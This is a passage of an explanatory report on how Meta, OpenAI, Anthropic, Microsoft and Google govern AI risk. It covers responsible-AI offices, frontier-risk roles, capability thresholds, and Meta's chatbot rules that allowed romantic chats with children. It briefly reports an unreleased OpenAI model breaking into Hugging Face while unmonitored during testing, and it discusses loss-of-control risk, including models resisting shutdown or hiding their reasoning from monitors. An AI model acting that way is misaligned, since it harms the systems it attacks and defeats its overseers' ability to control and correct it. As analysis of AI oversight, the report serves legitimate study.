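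EPIC, the US privacy group that had criticised Google's new principles, argued that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact. Meta pointed to the more than $8 billion it had invested in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. The error rate of the automated decisions would be better evidence than spending, but Meta gave NPR no such figure.

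The break-up of the Responsible AI team probably did not cause this plan. The team had never run the privacy and integrity reviews, and Facebook was already planning in 2021, when the team was near its largest, to automate more of the work of enforcing privacy decisions. Letting AI make most of the decisions went much further, however. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, told employees in March 2025 that the company wanted to simplify decisions and give product teams more power. NPR also reported pressure from competitors such as TikTok and OpenAI.

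Meta most likely made both decisions because it wanted to move faster. The break-up may still have made the plan riskier, since a central team experienced in measuring models' mistakes would have been well suited to testing an AI reviewer before Meta relied on it.

European users may notice less of the change. An internal announcement said Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union, where the law requires Meta to police its platforms more strictly.

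### The chatbot rules of 2025

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages. It set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story.

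The standards barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, encouraging users to break the law, or giving definitive medical or legal advice. They also banned hate speech, but made an exception that let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also make up a story about a living person if it added that the story was untrue.

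Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the document. Reuters did not name these people or report what each had read.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said already banned sexual role play between adults and minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The company had not revised other passages Reuters asked about and declined to share the new version.

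Stone's explanation leaves unclear how the rules were approved. Several departments had passed the document, which went beyond a single careless example and described in detail what a chatbot could tell a child. Either the approvers did not read those parts closely, or they read them and did not object. In a letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Edward Markey took the episode as evidence that Meta had no regard for child safety.

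Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post something offensive and one whose own software writes it. That distinction helps explain how such rules could come about. Meta had many years of experience deciding what users may post, and rules that tolerate ugly speech make more sense for that job than for a chatbot, whose words are the company's own product.

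Responsible Innovation, whose areas included safety and well-being, had more relevant expertise for preventing this than the Responsible AI team, which worked mainly on bias and documentation. An adviser from Responsible Innovation might have asked early on why a chatbot needed to flirt with anyone who could be a child. But the team's advice was optional, and Meta closed it in 2022, before forming the generative AI team. After November 2023, most of the Responsible AI team's remaining members were in the generative AI group, closer to the chatbots than before.

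Meta still had an ethicist with a senior title, and the document recorded that person's approval, which counts against the idea that the rules got through because no ethicist was left. The break-up could have contributed by leaving fewer people outside the product group who were free to object. To test this, an outsider would need to know when staff wrote the passages and whether anyone challenged them, and Meta has published neither.

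Meta then introduced new rules for teenagers' conversations with its chatbots, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes. In July 2026 it added alerts that tell parents when a child discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, according to *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Parents receive the alerts after the conversation has begun, so children still depend on how the chatbot replies.

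### Failures older than the break-up

Meta's best-known problems with AI began long before November 2023. In 2018 Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, where hate speech against the Rohingya minority had spread widely before and during a genocide. A task force under Chris Cox, the chief product officer, began studying polarisation in 2017 and proposed changes to the recommendation models. It acknowledged that some of these changes were "antigrowth". Most did not go ahead, and the task force disbanded.

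The Responsible AI team existed for most of the years in which critics made these complaints, but the problems were outside its assignment, so it did not solve them. Keeping the team together in 2023 with the same assignment would not have changed that.

Markey first wrote to Zuckerberg with concerns about the chatbots on 27 September 2023, seven weeks before The Information reported the break-up. Meta designed and launched the first celebrity chatbots while it still had a central, though shrinking, Responsible AI team.

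### Who is responsible in late 2026

Meta does not appear to have a single executive in charge of responsible AI in December 2026. The work once grouped under the five pillars is now split among several departments. Protti was responsible for privacy and product risk reviews when the automation began. Kevin Martin oversees global policy and had to plan the handover from Monika Bickert, the long-time head of content policy, who announced in March that she was leaving for Harvard, according to Reuters' *Meta's longtime content policy chief Bickert leaving to teach at Harvard* (2026). Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the models, is responsible for their safety.

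Dawn Song, a well-known safety specialist and professor of computer security at Berkeley, was briefly part of that division. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reported that she became a vice-president of AI research in June 2026. She worked under Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, according to *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, an article on the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin. Colleagues came with her from Virtue AI, a company she had co-founded that tests AI agents for weaknesses and builds safeguards for them.

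About three months later, Meta dismissed staff it had hired from Virtue AI. Jeon (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, a Korean account of a Semafor report, names Song among the June recruits but does not list those dismissed. Stone said the arrangement had not worked out as planned and cited a clash of working styles. He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still working on safety, alignment and risk management.

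Meta has taken some visible precautions with its newest products. According to Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed Muse, its latest AI system, for extra checks and that Meta works with outside evaluators. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent* describes an extensive effort to make Hatch, an AI agent, safe before release.

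The Muse delay is stronger evidence of restraint than anything the Responsible AI team could have ordered, because it held back a major product. But Zuckerberg has also argued that developers, rather than outside regulators, should decide how fast to go. At Meta, that leaves the decision to executives who also want the product to succeed. The company's separate framework for frontier risk covers only the gravest dangers.

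## How frontier-risk roles differ from responsible-AI roles

Frontier risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Two leading developers created senior jobs to deal with it. OpenAI has a head of preparedness, and Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer. Responsible-AI offices mainly examine how a product might affect people, while these newer roles examine what a model can do, sometimes before any product exists. Only Anthropic's officer has written authority to share in the final decision.

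### OpenAI's head of preparedness

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of its framework for severe risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The job included building tests, coordinating safeguards and writing threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to a particular harm, according to CIOL's *OpenAI seeks head of preparedness as AI risks move center stage*.

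OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of ability has two capability thresholds:

- At "High", a model makes an existing danger significantly worse. For example, it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model.
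- At "Critical", a model creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI then needs safeguards even while it is still developing the model.

Two reports supply the evidence. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests. Staff run these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might get past a model's refusals. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a severe harm could happen, the protection against each, and the remaining risk.

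Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders whom management appoints for one-year terms. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision, without waiting for the group if necessary. The board can reverse that decision.

OpenAI's framework does not mention a head of preparedness, so whoever holds the job has influence by producing the evidence and advising the people who decide. Jen Gennai was in a similar position at Google, where her team examined projects but more senior people settled the hard cases. The companies differ in that OpenAI's board has written power to reverse a decision, whereas Microsoft describes its board committee only as receiving reports and giving guidance.

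Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board in September 2026. He wrote on joining that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

### Who does the job now

Aleksander Madry was OpenAI's head of preparedness in 2024, when the company announced the board committee. It is less clear who, if anyone, held the title in late 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president.

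In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

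In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, so the dispute is mainly about whether they still form a team. The reply did not mention a head of preparedness. If Jain is the only person who sees all three areas, OpenAI has made much the same trade-off as Microsoft and Google did with their ethics specialists, and fewer people compare one risk with another.

### The first "Critical" model

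In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

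A responsible-AI office that waits for a product or customer deal would have had nothing to review at that point. But the case also revealed weaknesses in the framework. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical, but announced a rewrite only after concluding that Astra might already be Critical.

An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A system that adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold depends on staff noticing in time that the model has reached it. OpenAI now requires closer monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing power it needs.

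### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the responsible scaling officer six duties:

- propose changes to the policy
- approve decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments
- check that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
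- deal with reports that someone may have broken it
- decide how it applies in unclear cases

The officer's main evidence is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In-house experts write it and colleagues criticise the draft. The report covers the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

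The chief executive and the officer make the final decision together, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If the chief executive and officer rely heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a company in a race can nearly always point to a competitor. Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust the power to request an outside review.

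On paper, Anthropic's officer has more authority than OpenAI's head of preparedness, and more than Microsoft has publicly described for Natasha Crampton. But Anthropic does not specify in the policy who settles a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, or who can dismiss the officer.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, had taken on the role by October 2024, according to AI Productivity, a technology site. A co-founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee can. But a chief science officer also has a stake in the research he is judging, a conflict similar to Kevin Scott's at Microsoft. As partial protection against this, Anthropic lets staff report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct.

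The officer now has fewer fixed rules to enforce. In the policy's first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the safeguards it plans for itself from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

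Anthropic can also pause when the policy doesn't require it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No responsible-AI office at Microsoft, Google or Meta is known to have obtained anything as broad. But because Amodei announced the pause himself, it is better evidence of a chief executive's power than of the officer's influence.

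### The roles compared on five points

The responsible-AI column describes the reviews at Microsoft and Google, because Meta's Responsible AI team had no comparable power to review launches.

| | Responsible-AI offices | Frontier-risk roles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | At Microsoft, a use that could seriously affect life chances, safety or rights; at Google, a proposed project or launch | A model that may have reached a capability threshold; at Anthropic, also a regular reporting date | A police force asks for facial recognition; a model learns to find unknown security flaws |
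| Object reviewed | A product, research project or customer deal | A model, including one that only employees use | Copilot Cowork, an office agent; Astra before its release |
| Harms covered | Discrimination, injury, loss of rights and other harms to people or groups | Mass casualties, enormous economic damage or loss of control over AI | An unfair loan refusal; an engineered pandemic |
| Evidence | Intended uses, people affected and tests of the product | Tests of dangerous abilities, threat models and tests of safeguards | A speech system's error rate by accent; whether a chatbot helps a novice make a pathogen |
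| Formal decision | Google: senior experts or executives in hard cases. Microsoft: final authority in a dispute not published | OpenAI: chief executive or deputy. Anthropic: chief executive and officer together | Google Cloud's committee declines a lending project; OpenAI's chief executive accepts or rejects advice to delay a model |

Responsible-AI and frontier-risk reviews are hard to merge because they rely on different evidence. A sociolinguist who can find out why a speech system fails for some speakers and a virologist who tests a chatbot's laboratory advice may know nothing about each other's fields.

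### A hospital that wants to rank patients

Suppose a company has both a Sensitive Uses review like Microsoft's and a frontier review like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It sells a capable general-purpose model, and a hospital wants to use the model to rank 1,000 patients waiting for a heart scan. The hospital can scan 100 of them this week, and exactly 100 need a scan urgently.

In a trial, the model ranks 88 of the 100 urgent patients in the top 100. These include 72 of the 80 whose notes are in English but only 16 of the 20 whose notes are translations, so the model misses 10% of the first group and 20% of the second.

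The Sensitive Uses review would probably catch this. Deciding which patients get priority is one of Microsoft's examples of a sensitive use, so the sales staff would have to report the deal. Reviewers who asked for results by group would see the gap that the overall figure of 88% doesn't show. They could require better translations, have a doctor check every ranking, and forbid the hospital to use the scores for anything else.

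They would be less likely to discover that the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Their case is about one hospital and its patients, so it gives them no reason to test the model's knowledge of pathogens. They would also miss the unfair ranking if the sales staff never reported the deal.

The frontier reviewers would have tested the model for weapons and hacking abilities before the company released it. They would have no reason to repeat those tests for this sale, because using the model to rank patients gives it no new dangerous ability. Anthropic's officer might see the contract if it were large enough, but would check it against a policy on catastrophic risk, which has no test for whether a waiting list is fair.

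OpenAI's framework might not cover the ranking even if it caused many deaths. If the model's mistakes killed thousands of patients across thousands of hospitals, the harm would meet OpenAI's definition of severe, but medical ranking is not one of the three tracked areas. OpenAI also tracks only "net new" risks, meaning harms that nobody could have caused with older tools, and hospitals could already rank patients badly with older software. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other safety rules, so somebody else at either company might still stop the sale.

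The frontier review would matter if the hospital also had an infectious-disease laboratory and asked the company to switch off the filters that block questions about dangerous pathogens. The frontier staff would have to assess whether the laboratory's researchers were trustworthy and whether an outsider could get into their accounts. The Sensitive Uses team might also recognise the danger, since it considers foreseeable misuse, but would need the frontier specialists to measure it.

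### Quiñonero Candela's move to OpenAI

At least one person has led both kinds of work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela founded Facebook's Society and AI Lab in 2018 and led its Responsible AI team until 2021. In 2024 he took charge of preparedness at OpenAI, after Madry moved to another job there. He left preparedness in July 2025 to run OpenAI's recruiting, and five months later the company advertised for a new head of preparedness.

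His experience writing guidelines and measuring models' faults at Facebook was useful in his new job at OpenAI. There he worked with a framework under which test results could hold back a release, although the chief executive still made the final decision.

Quiñonero Candela's career shows that OpenAI considered these skills transferable, but it is one case. His predecessor, Madry, was an MIT professor who studied how to make machine-learning models reliable under attack. Quiñonero Candela had also spent years building large machine-learning systems before he worked on responsible AI, and OpenAI may have valued that experience more.

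### Did the new roles grow out of the old ones?

One view is that frontier-risk work continues responsible AI under a new name. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI wrote that its framework would "complement and extend" its existing work on risk. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which approved either company's decisions to release models above a capability threshold. So Microsoft, which had the most developed responsible-AI office, was using such a threshold before OpenAI published its framework.

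Frontier-risk and responsible-AI reviewers also follow similar procedures, collecting evidence before a release, proposing safeguards and sending hard cases to executives. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised for a head of preparedness, he mentioned models' effects on mental health, a subject closer to Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy than to bioweapons.

The other view is that the new roles came from a separate concern with catastrophe. Amodei, who joined the field in 2014, dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Microsoft's leaders founded Aether the same year. Anthropic had no older responsible-AI office from which its officer's job could have grown.

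The history partly supports both views. The fear of catastrophe arose separately, but companies dealt with it through reviews and committees like those they already used for other risks.

Some critics say the focus on frontier risk draws attention and money away from everyday harms. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two of their co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm from systems already in use.

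OpenAI defends its narrow definition by arguing that the most severe risks deserve attention in proportion to their size. This is a reasonable way to decide what a specialist team should study, since a small chance of a pandemic can matter more than a common but minor fault. It does not settle how much a company should spend on other problems, such as patients waiting too long for scans, which good tests for bioweapons do not solve.

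Frontier-risk roles probably did not cause the 2022 cuts to older teams. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and Microsoft made its large cut to Ethics and Society that October, about a year before Anthropic published its first frontier-risk policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its first framework that December. Pressure to release products and save money is a better explanation for those cuts. It is more plausible that frontier-risk work displaced older teams' work after 2023, but to show this, a company would have to publish what it spends on each over several years.

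There is clearer evidence that persuasion lost its place. OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would deal with them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. That document covers "harmful manipulation", so OpenAI returned to a closely related subject because of legal requirements.

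## Who decides on frontier risk at Microsoft, Google and Meta today

At all three companies, senior managers decide whether to release a model that may have dangerous abilities. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance, or people they appoint, accept or reject a written recommendation. Google gives the decision to councils of senior staff, and Meta gives it to senior leaders it does not name. Of the old responsible-AI offices, only Microsoft's has a written part in the process, and that part concerns the rules more than the models. Google and Meta, but not Microsoft, have also signed an agreement with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

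### The board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft originally relied on OpenAI for its most capable models, which OpenAI developed on Microsoft's supercomputers, so the two companies reviewed the models together. In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, well before any law required such a review.

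Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release or its use in another product. Staff from both companies then wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial testing and sometimes of outside evaluations. They based this work on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of releasing models. After the board's review, Microsoft separately checked the product containing the model, because it could add safeguards there.

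The Office of Responsible AI therefore indirectly influenced frontier decisions from early on, through its rulebook. GPT-4 was among the models that went through the process. But Microsoft described the board without giving its thresholds or naming its members, and both companies stood to gain from a release.

### The Bing test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval first. He also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

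Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the newspaper published the story, he said that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's correction confirms its main point, though not his claim that the board failed to act once it knew. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned the episode in his briefings to OpenAI's directors.

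Microsoft may have thought a small test was not a release. Jen Gennai similarly argued that Bard was a preview and did not need the usual steps. This reasoning is weak in both cases because members of the public were using the products and could be harmed by them. The India test also exposed a practical flaw in the joint board, which could review only the models that somebody brought to it.

### How Microsoft looks for dangerous abilities

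Microsoft now builds powerful models of its own, and its main policy for them is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework grew out of commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. Microsoft published it in February 2025 and revised it a year later. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 version describes a role for the Deployment Safety Board in the decision to release a model.

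Staff begin with a screening test, the "leading indicator assessment". They measure six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- planning, independent action and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering

These abilities are not dangerous in themselves. The idea is that a model with poor scientific reasoning is unlikely to give much help to someone designing a chemical weapon, so specialists can focus on stronger models. A benchmark must still be hard to be useful for screening, so Microsoft uses only those on which the best models typically score below 70%.

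Staff run the screening during and after the main stage of training, after the later stages that refine the model, and before deployment. They repeat it at least every six months. If a model does well enough, testers assess it more deeply and try to bring out its full abilities. They may train it further on the dangerous task, connect it to suitable tools or set several copies to work together. Microsoft tells them to assume the resources of a relevant attacker.

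The testers then rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. The table gives the two upper thresholds in simplified form.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or a person with moderate skills meaningful help with a known one | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a person with few skills |
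| Cyberattacks | Gives a person with low to medium skills meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Helps a person with few skills to find and exploit major weaknesses, or lets a well-funded expert carry out new attacks on well-defended targets |
| Autonomy | Completes varied tasks worth several days of human work, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level | Automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

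Microsoft allows models rated low or medium risk to be released under its ordinary responsible-AI rules. If a model is rated high or critical, staff must add safeguards and retest it until the rating falls to medium or low. If they cannot reduce a risk enough, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment.

Microsoft bases its security rules on the first rating, made before safeguards, rather than the second, because a thief who copied the model could remove its safeguards. For example, a filter that refuses questions about nerve agents makes the model's knowledge harder to reach but doesn't erase it. Developers must encrypt a high-rated model and protect it against most criminal groups and disloyal employees. Microsoft admits that security practices for critical models still need work.

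The word "meaningful" in the thresholds also gives testers a lot of discretion. Microsoft defends this by saying that the science is young and that flexible descriptions suit many kinds of model. Testers may also consider how much a model adds to what people can already get from other tools, including models that anyone can download. Anthropic requires extra approvals when its leaders rely heavily on this "marginal risk" argument, but Microsoft's framework has no equivalent requirement.

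### Who recommends and who decides at Microsoft

Once the tests are complete, the executives receive the ratings from before and after the safeguards, together with a recommendation. The recommendation has to make the case that:

1. safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium
2. the model's additional benefits outweigh the risk that remains
3. the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy release

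The "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)" make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out everything the model could do.

Microsoft does not name the officers who make the final decision or specify who writes the recommendation. The officers are most likely Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, who lead the Responsible AI Council, but the words "or their delegates" make this less certain. Microsoft sets no minimum rank for a delegate and does not require one to come from outside the unit that built the model, so the officers could in principle delegate the decision to an executive who wants the model released.

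The 2026 version of the framework gives one decision, whether to bring in outside evaluators, to experts who are independent of the development team. Internal auditors and the board also oversee how the company follows the framework. But unlike OpenAI's, it doesn't explicitly give the board the power to reverse a release.

The 2026 framework mentions Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, once. She reviews any update to Microsoft's frontier practices before the company adopts it. She can therefore object if colleagues want to weaken a test, but reviewing an update is not the same as approving it. She may also take part in decisions on particular models, as a delegate or as an author of the recommendation, but the framework does not require it.

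Her office has more influence through the Responsible AI Standard, which is consistent with the framework and applies to frontier models whatever their rating. Microsoft told the OECD in its submission that frontier risks need steps beyond its general programme. The ordinary rules also cover what the framework leaves out. For example, frontier staff document the risk that a model may discriminate, but leave much of the further testing to whoever builds a product with it.

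### What changed in February 2026

When Microsoft revised its framework, it made some parts stricter and others looser. It added a screening test after the later stages of training, and it now promises to publish any material change within 30 days. It also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the original three dangerous capabilities.

Microsoft also changed its rules on which models to screen. In 2025 it screened any model that its teams were optimising for frontier abilities or expected to have them, plus any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It now screens models that fall under the frontier rules in laws such as the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens any model that it has retrained using more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

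Tying the scope to the law makes it harder for Microsoft to narrow that scope for its own convenience. But these laws rely largely on the amount of computing used in training. A small, efficient model with unexpected abilities would clearly have qualified in 2025 if its developers had anticipated them, but it might now fall outside the written rule.

Microsoft also dropped its 2025 promise to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now repeats the assessment only when something material changes, such as when customers gain the ability to retrain the model. It discusses improvements to the framework at least once a year, instead of every six months. The first change matters more because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after its release, though the screening test every six months partly protects against this.

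In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft wrote that the update did "not reflect shifts in operational policy" and mainly gave outsiders more information. That is hard to reconcile with the longer intervals, unless Microsoft never followed the shorter ones or still follows them voluntarily. Microsoft is more direct in the framework's change log, where it attributes the new timing to regulation and emerging industry standards.

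### Loss of control without a threshold

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut it down once it is deployed. Adding it to the framework was a real step, because the original three capabilities mostly concerned misuse by people. But Microsoft has not set thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation. It says it is still researching how to test for both risks before deployment and how much of each to accept.

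The executives could therefore receive a recommendation that rates a model medium for cyberattacks and low for weapons, but their staff have no published scale for rating loss of control. The autonomy thresholds help somewhat, because a model that can do little by itself is less likely to escape supervision. But they measure competence, not whether a competent model would resist being switched off.

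The phrase "when deployed" is also a weakness because it leaves out testing, which is when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Yet Microsoft wrote in its transparency report that AI agents need safeguards and monitoring during tests too.

In 2025 Microsoft listed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning among its possible safeguards. The 2026 version of the list omits it. Microsoft may still do this monitoring, but the omission matters because a model's reasoning is one of the few places where staff might notice an attempt to deceive them.

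### MAI-Thinking-1 as an example

MAI-Thinking-1 is Microsoft's medium-sized, general-purpose reasoning model. Its developers identified a wider range of risks than they had for the company's image generators, including harmful content, acting as an agent and misuse for cyberattacks. Microsoft first offered the model to selected customers, then tested it more broadly and opened a public preview in August 2026.

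Microsoft has published only this outline in its transparency report, but the framework describes what the review should involve if the model is in scope. Microsoft advertises MAI-Thinking-1 for its top results on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Advanced software engineering is one of the six abilities in the screening, so a strong enough result in that area could trigger the deeper assessment.

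If the testers then gave the model hacking tools and found that it helped a person with modest skills write complex malicious software, they would rate its cyberattack risk as high. The developers might train it to refuse such requests, filter its answers and monitor how customers use it. If a second round of tests showed that a determined user could now get help only with parts of a simple phishing attack, the rating would fall to medium. The executives or their delegates would then decide, with a written recommendation in front of them.

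In the transparency report's account of MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft doesn't give the model's ratings, say whether a deeper assessment took place or name the person who approved the release. Microsoft promises in the framework to publish each model's risk classification, and it may have done so for MAI-Thinking-1 in the model's own documentation. The account alone shows that the release was gradual, but not whether the framework had any effect.

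Microsoft's framework requires the screening before "deployment" but does not define the word, so it is unclear whether the private preview counts, as it was with the India test. Selected business customers who know they have a preview are better informed than members of the public using a search engine, but a dangerous model could still do harm in their hands. The safest reading is that all the reviews must come before a preview.

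### What authority Microsoft AI holds

Microsoft AI, the unit led by Mustafa Suleyman, makes the MAI models. It announced its "superintelligence" team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. The team aims to develop very advanced AI that works within limits and stays in the service of people.

On 14 September 2026 the unit published a draft of its own rules, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), for public comment. Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The draft forbids the models to resist being shut down or to hide their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models in *Microsoft Drafts Code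 Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026).

Microsoft AI's code states how a model should behave, while the framework determines whether the company may release it. Suleyman's unit has a great deal of authority over how models behave, because it trains them and writes the rules for their conduct. It also does much of the early testing. For instance, after launching its first image model, the unit built its own platform for safety tests, which supplement those run by Microsoft's central teams. Its staff also checked more than 2,000 pictures from the second model by hand.

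The framework gives the final decision on release to the executives responsible for AI governance and does not give Suleyman a separate vote. He could still have a strong influence, since his unit supplies much of the evidence and could receive delegated authority.

Microsoft AI has drafted a rule that its models must not resist shutdown, while the company-wide framework has no threshold for loss of control. The rule partly fills that gap, but it means that the unit that builds the models also sets the standard for them. Compliance is also hard to check, because a model that hides its reasoning well would appear to be following the rule. The Office of Responsible AI or the central AI Red Team would judge compliance more independently than the developers.

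Suleyman has also argued for more outside scrutiny. In *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety* (Herrera, 2026), he said that coordination between AI companies would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. Two weeks later, Microsoft declined to join its competitors in an agreement that included outside audits.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", cover areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Testers look for early signs that a model is approaching a level, so staff have time to prepare a response.

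In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google named three bodies that could approve the response: Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that had reached a critical level could go on general release only after the appropriate body accepted a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough. In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to the framework and extended safety-case reviews to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

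Google said in April 2025 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, and that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King. King later helped present Google's annual responsible-AI report.

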